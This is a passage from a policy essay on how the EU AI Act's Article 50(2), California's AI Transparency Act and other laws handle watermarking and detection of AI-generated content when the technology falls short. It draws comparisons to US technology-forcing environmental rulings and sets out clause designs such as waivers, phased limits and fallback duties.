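The words "as far as this is technically feasible" limit the duty in Article 50(2) to what technology can do. The EU Code of Practice (Bontcheva et al.) states that, as of June 2026, no single marking technique meets all the article's requirements for most content, especially content that can spread online. The Code therefore calls for two layers of marking, which are judged together. One layer is enough for an AI system built into a physical product whose output can't leave the device. If that layer is metadata, the Code's robustness measure does not apply.

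Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. Because the decoder may give misleading results, signatories may restrict it to verified experts, including regulators, police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. Ball (2026) reported on 5 October in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that Anthropic offered text detection only as a private preview for such groups, while its public checker handled files.

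Restricting access may stop casual users from misreading a result, but it doesn't make the decoder more accurate. A school can qualify as an expert user, while an accused student probably can't. The student then couldn't check whether the same decoder also flags an old essay. But the Code requires signatories to provide a signed record of a check on request, with the time and a fingerprint of the text, so the student can at least ask the school for proof of what it tested.

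The restriction must end once more reliable decoders become the state of the art. The Code sets no date or error rate to mark that point, and it does not specify who decides when it has been reached.

The Code makes forensic detection optional because its drafters did not consider it mature enough. That judgment fits the evidence on images, audio and video better than the evidence on English prose, where the best commercial detectors now make few errors. Those detectors still can't tell one provider's output from another's, as the Code calls for. Even so, a single judgment on all forensic detection, written in June 2026, will soon be out of date.

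Companies also influence what counts as feasible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed the 200-token minimum for text watermarks with major providers. Consulting them makes sense because they run the systems, but some apparent limits are design choices. For example, with a decoder whose false positive rate is just under 1%, the watermark described earlier, which makes a quarter of the vocabulary green, is detected in about 80% of marked 200-token texts if it raises the average share of green tokens to 35.6%, and in about 95% if it raises the share to 38.4%. A provider stuck at 80% might only need to bias its model slightly more toward green tokens, which would further restrict its word choice. When a provider says a requirement is not feasible, the authority should ask what trade-offs a stronger watermark would involve.

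### The date moves

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the marking duty for systems already on the market. It gave their providers until 2 December 2026, four months longer than providers of new systems. The stated reason was to let companies adapt without disrupting the market. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

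The extension was not tied to accuracy, so nobody had to show in December that a decoder had improved since August. The same regulation delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. Recognised tests for watermarks were also missing, but the EU kept the marking duty and let companies use their own benchmarks. The extension also favoured established products, since a start-up that launched a system in August had to mark its output from the first day.

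In October 2025, California's governor signed a law that delayed the start of the AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The act was then in effect for about eight weeks before the legislature rewrote it. In August, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) still advised companies to check whether the pending amendments had passed before settling their compliance plans.

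The rewrite was partly a response to weak marking technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes the bill's author, who argued that some marking methods could not yet withstand file compression, added noise or forgery. The amended act applies the condition "to the extent it is technically feasible" to the whole marking duty, but not to the separate duty to offer a verification tool. A provider that can't feasibly mark a certain kind of audio is therefore excused from marking it but, on a literal reading, must still offer a tool that lets users assess whether its system made the recording.

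According to the bill on CalMatters, the new text also stops a suit filed before the rewrite from continuing if the amended act allows the conduct. For example, the old act required providers to offer users a visible label, and the new one doesn't. At $5,000 a day, a provider that offered no label between 2 August and 29 September would have owed up to $295,000, but a suit filed over this in those weeks would now fail.

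Further duties begin in January 2027 for large platforms and sites that host AI models for download, and in January 2028 for makers of cameras and recorders, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

The public evidence of compliance so far comes mostly from signatures, help pages and outside audits. CADE reports that 190 organisations have signed at least one part of the Code (*EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*). The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the part on marking and detection. For signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

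Signatures don't show that the tools work, or even that they exist. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS found no public checker at about half the AI companies they examined. In October, Ball found that Anthropic was watermarking text from models launched since 2 August but not yet from older ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and that OpenAI gave no date for marking text. OpenAI has since introduced a text watermark, so the December deadline may have had some effect. The grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so until then authorities could not fine their providers for failing to mark output.

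### The company withdraws the tool

In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier for AI-written text. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if one essay in ten were AI-written, about a quarter of the essays it flagged would be AI-written. OpenAI published the error rates at launch and warned against using the tool as the main basis for a decision. It withdrew the classifier in July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

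No law required OpenAI to offer the classifier, so the company could remove it immediately. Removing it protected future users but did not help writers the tool had already wrongly flagged.

Signatories of the EU Code have less freedom. They may retire a detection solution only if they replace it with one that has "the same or better detection capabilities" and can still read older marks. This protects people who need to check older content, but the wording could block a useful change. Suppose a provider's decoder catches 90% of marked images and wrongly flags 2% of unmarked ones, and the provider wants to replace it with one that catches 85% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Most users would be better off, yet a strict reader could say the new decoder detects less.

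The same clause may discourage companies from adding a forensic detector. A provider that adds one and later finds it unreliable might have to match the detector's capabilities before removing it, a problem it would not have if it had never offered one. If a company closes, the Code requires it to give its decoder to the market surveillance authorities but not to the public, who would still come across the marked images.

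### The threshold makes the tool useless

A company that must keep offering a tool can meet a limit on one kind of error by moving the decision threshold. The rows below show how much this could change the results of OpenAI's withdrawn classifier. The first row gives its published rates. The others assume that its scores for human and AI text follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to match those rates.

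| Setting | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught | Flags that are right if 10% of texts are AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 9% | 26% | 24% |
| Wrong flags capped at 1% | 1% | 5% | 36% |
| Wrong flags capped at 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 48% |
| At least 95% of AI texts caught | 83% | 95% | 11% |

With false positives capped at 0.1%, the classifier would meet a strict limit but miss 992 of every 1,000 AI texts. If it were set to catch 95% of AI texts, it would also flag most human-written texts, and a flagged text would be barely more likely to be AI-made than one picked at random.

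In Jabarian and Imas's tests, GPTZero could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing. The EU Code could be read to allow this setting, because its glossary, taken literally, defines the error rate as false positives alone. An authority could answer that text a decoder almost never finds does not meet Article 50(2)'s requirement that it be "detectable".

Capping both the false positive and false negative rates at the same threshold closes this loophole, but a provider whose tool can't meet both caps is then in breach at every setting. A law could let such a provider disclose that its tool falls short and publish the best pair of error rates it can reach. Users would learn more from that than from a tool that technically complies but detects nothing.

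### The regulator leaves the power unused

The UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Before Parliament passed it, Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather leave the country than weaken their encryption. On 6 September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and where the technology had been accredited as accurate enough. He added that Ofcom could not use the power if no suitable technology existed. Signal welcomed the statement, but the government said its position had not changed.

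The accreditation condition is in the Act, but the broader assurance about feasibility comes from the minister's statement. Under *Pepper v Hart* (1992), UK courts can consult such statements when legislation is ambiguous, but a judge who finds the Act clear may ignore them. The assurance therefore gives companies weaker protection than a feasibility clause would.

The accuracy condition prevented Ofcom from using the power for three years, because the government did not publish the minimum standards until September 2026. No messages were wrongly flagged under an order in that time, but companies could not tell whether Ofcom would ever issue one. The Act partly addresses this uncertainty by requiring Ofcom to report every year on technology that meets the standards or is being developed to meet them.

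Accuracy was also only part of the dispute. When messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company can't read them, so scanning would have to happen on the user's phone before encryption. People would object to that even if the detector never made a mistake. An accuracy standard can delay such a system without settling whether the state should have one.

### Judges review the target

US courts have more experience with targets that technology has not reached. *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) concerned a 1970 law that required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. Manufacturers could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year suspension if, among other things, they had tried in good faith and effective technology was not available. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused their requests.

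The EPA predicted that manufacturers could comply after adjusting the available test results with assumptions about fuel and wear. It had not relied on cars that had run the required 50,000 miles within the limits. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the companies had to show that the technology was unavailable, and that the EPA then had to show that its prediction method was reliable. The EPA had not done so, and the court sent the decision back.

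The judges also compared the harm from each possible mistake. An unnecessary suspension would mean somewhat dirtier cars for a year, while wrongly refusing one could badly damage a major industry. The court left the 90% target in place, and Ruckelshaus then granted the suspension and set interim limits.

*American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013) concerned cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from plant material such as stalks and wood. Congress had set a target of 500 million gallons for 2012 but told the EPA to lower the target to the amount the agency expected to be available. The EPA forecast 8.65 million gallons and required refiners to buy their share or pay for credits. The year before, it had forecast several million gallons, but refiners had been able to buy none.

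The same appeals court struck down the 2012 figure. The EPA had leaned towards a high forecast to encourage the biofuel industry, and the judges held that the law called for a neutral one. They accepted that Congress can push an industry to develop new technology, but here the penalty fell on refiners, who were the biofuel producers' customers and could do little to make them succeed.

Neither ruling binds a court in California or the EU, and both interpret statutes with their own rules for relaxing a target. No agency has set an accuracy figure under Article 50(2) or California's act for a court to review, so a company would more likely raise feasibility as a defence against a fine. The rulings' reasoning would matter more if a public body set an error limit. That body would need tests of real tools under the conditions the limit covers, since predicting performance on compressed images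 from results on clean ones resembles the EPA's adjustment of its car data.

The biofuel case is relevant to who should carry the duty. A company that watermarks its own output controls both the mark and the decoder, as a carmaker controls its engines. A school that buys a detector is closer to a refiner. So is a small company that builds on another firm's AI model, because it remains responsible under the Code for marks it can't improve. Large social media platforms, which India requires to check users' declarations, fall in between, since they can afford to build detectors but don't control the generators.

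### Forcing the technology

Some laws deliberately set a standard that nobody can yet meet, in the hope that companies will invent a way. The main argument for these technology-forcing limits is that companies know better than regulators what they could achieve with more effort, and have reason to understate it. If a law requires only what is feasible today, companies may not even want to improve their tools, since a better tool raises the standard for everyone. A fixed limit with a deadline gives them a reason to invest in improvement.

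The car industry is the usual example. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, warned in 1970 that the exhaust rules could halt car production after 1 January 1975. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, and Honda met the original 1975 limits without one by using a new engine design. Manufacturers reached the full 90% reduction around 1980, after several delays.

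Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, is a second case. It causes cancer in exposed workers, and in 1974 the US workplace safety agency cut the permitted exposure to one part per million. Producers said they could not comply, but a court upheld the limit, and within a few years plants were meeting it.

People remember the successes of technology-forcing rules, which require more than existing technology can do, better than the failures. The cellulosic biofuel targets failed. In 1990, California required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no exhaust emissions. It dropped the 1998 requirement in 1996 because batteries were not good enough. Such rules seem to work best where a solution is already close and the regulated companies can build it themselves.

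Unlike catalytic converters, detectors also have to work against people trying to pass off AI content as genuine. These people change their methods whenever detection improves, and the provider can't control them. Mathematical limits also rule out a watermark that survives every attacker able to preserve the content's quality, and no deadline can change that.

The objection is right about deliberate removal and about forensic detection of new generators. It is much weaker for false positives on genuine content, because ordinary photographers and writers are not trying to trigger a detector. It is also weak for a provider's own unaltered output. OpenAI has already strengthened its text watermark for languages where detection was weak, which suggests that the weakness was partly due to a lack of effort.

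Adaptation also occurs in other regulated fields. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it, and US regulators found in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. In that case, the regulated company was the one adapting. A detector vendor facing a forcing limit would be similarly tempted to tune its tool to the test, so such a limit needs outside testing even more than a modest one does.

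When one company meets a forcing limit, its competitors have a harder time calling the limit impossible, as Honda's competitors did after its engine met one. In Google's comparison of image watermarks, its own system's watermarks survived ordinary processing far better than those of three research systems. If an outside laboratory confirmed such a result, a regulator could cite it against a provider that claims it cannot comply. But if only Google's technology met the limit, competitors might have to license it, and Google would gain influence over who could comply.

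### Clauses for a tool that does not yet exist

Legislators can decide in advance what happens if the technology isn't ready. The clauses they can use differ mainly in who decides that a tool has fallen short and whether anyone outside the company finds out.

| Clause | What happens if no tool complies | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | The duty shrinks at once | Article 50(2); California's marking duty | The company judges first, in private |
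| Phased limits | A loose limit tightens on fixed dates | California's 1990 rule on zero-emission cars | The dates are guesses |
| Waiver with published reasons | A regulator excuses a company for a set time | The one-year suspension for carmakers | Needs expert staff and quick decisions |
| Automatic review | A body resets the limit at fixed intervals | The EPA's yearly biofuel forecast | Can settle at whatever the industry offers |
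| Fallback duty | A lesser duty takes over | Expert-only access to text decoders | The lesser duty may become permanent |
| Expiry | The rule or exemption lapses unless renewed | California's exemption for assistive technology | Legislators may keep extending it |

A feasibility clause is the cheapest option to run, and it keeps a law from demanding the impossible. But a company that decides a 95% detection rate isn't feasible doesn't have to tell anyone until an authority asks. A waiver would be more open, because the company would have to apply with its test results, and the regulator would publish its reasons, the error rates the company reached and the waiver's end date. Competitors with better tools could then object. The regulator could withhold details of which edits erase a watermark, since those might help attackers, and still publish the overall rates.

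Phased limits suit problems that steady work can solve, such as weak watermarks in smaller languages. A law could require 70% detection in every official EU language in the first year and 90% in the third, both at a 1% false positive rate. These numbers are illustrative, and California's experience with electric cars shows how easily such dates turn out wrong. Tying each step to a test result would involve less guesswork. For example, the limit could tighten a year after two unrelated providers had met the next level in an independent test. But providers might hold back improvements to avoid triggering the next step.

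**Review** needs a fixed interval and a stated question. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission and the AI Board must "regularly" monitor codes of practice and evaluate whether the codes achieve their objectives. The Act sets no interval for this and doesn't require them to measure error rates. The biofuel ruling suggests that a review clause should also state whether the new figure is meant to predict what tools will achieve or to push developers to improve them, because a body that mixes the two risks a lawsuit.

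A fallback duty is the clause most likely to help the public while the technology is weak, provided that companies can perform it. Visible labels were one candidate, since anyone can read them without a decoder, but California dropped the duty to offer them. The bill's author argued that labels lead people to assume that everything unlabelled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected that visible labels are still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both points have merit, and the author's applies to hidden marks too, since people can take "no watermark found" to mean that content is authentic.

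As an easier fallback, Ball suggests that a company that can't mark text reliably could still explain, beside the button that generates the text, which of its outputs carry a mark and who can check them. That explanation would be more useful if it also gave the decoder's error rates.

As a fallback, the European Commission may adopt binding common rules for marking and detection if it finds a code of practice inadequate. Those rules could include error limits. But the power is optional, and the Commission has already found the present Code adequate.

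Expiry dates work better on exemptions than on protections. California exempts AI systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who can't speak, until January 2029. From then on, their output must carry a hidden mark that also states that the system is assistive, so developers have a fixed period to meet the requirement. If a limit on false positives expired, wrongly flagged writers would lose their protection unless the legislature acted in time, and the companies subject to the limit could just wait for it to end.
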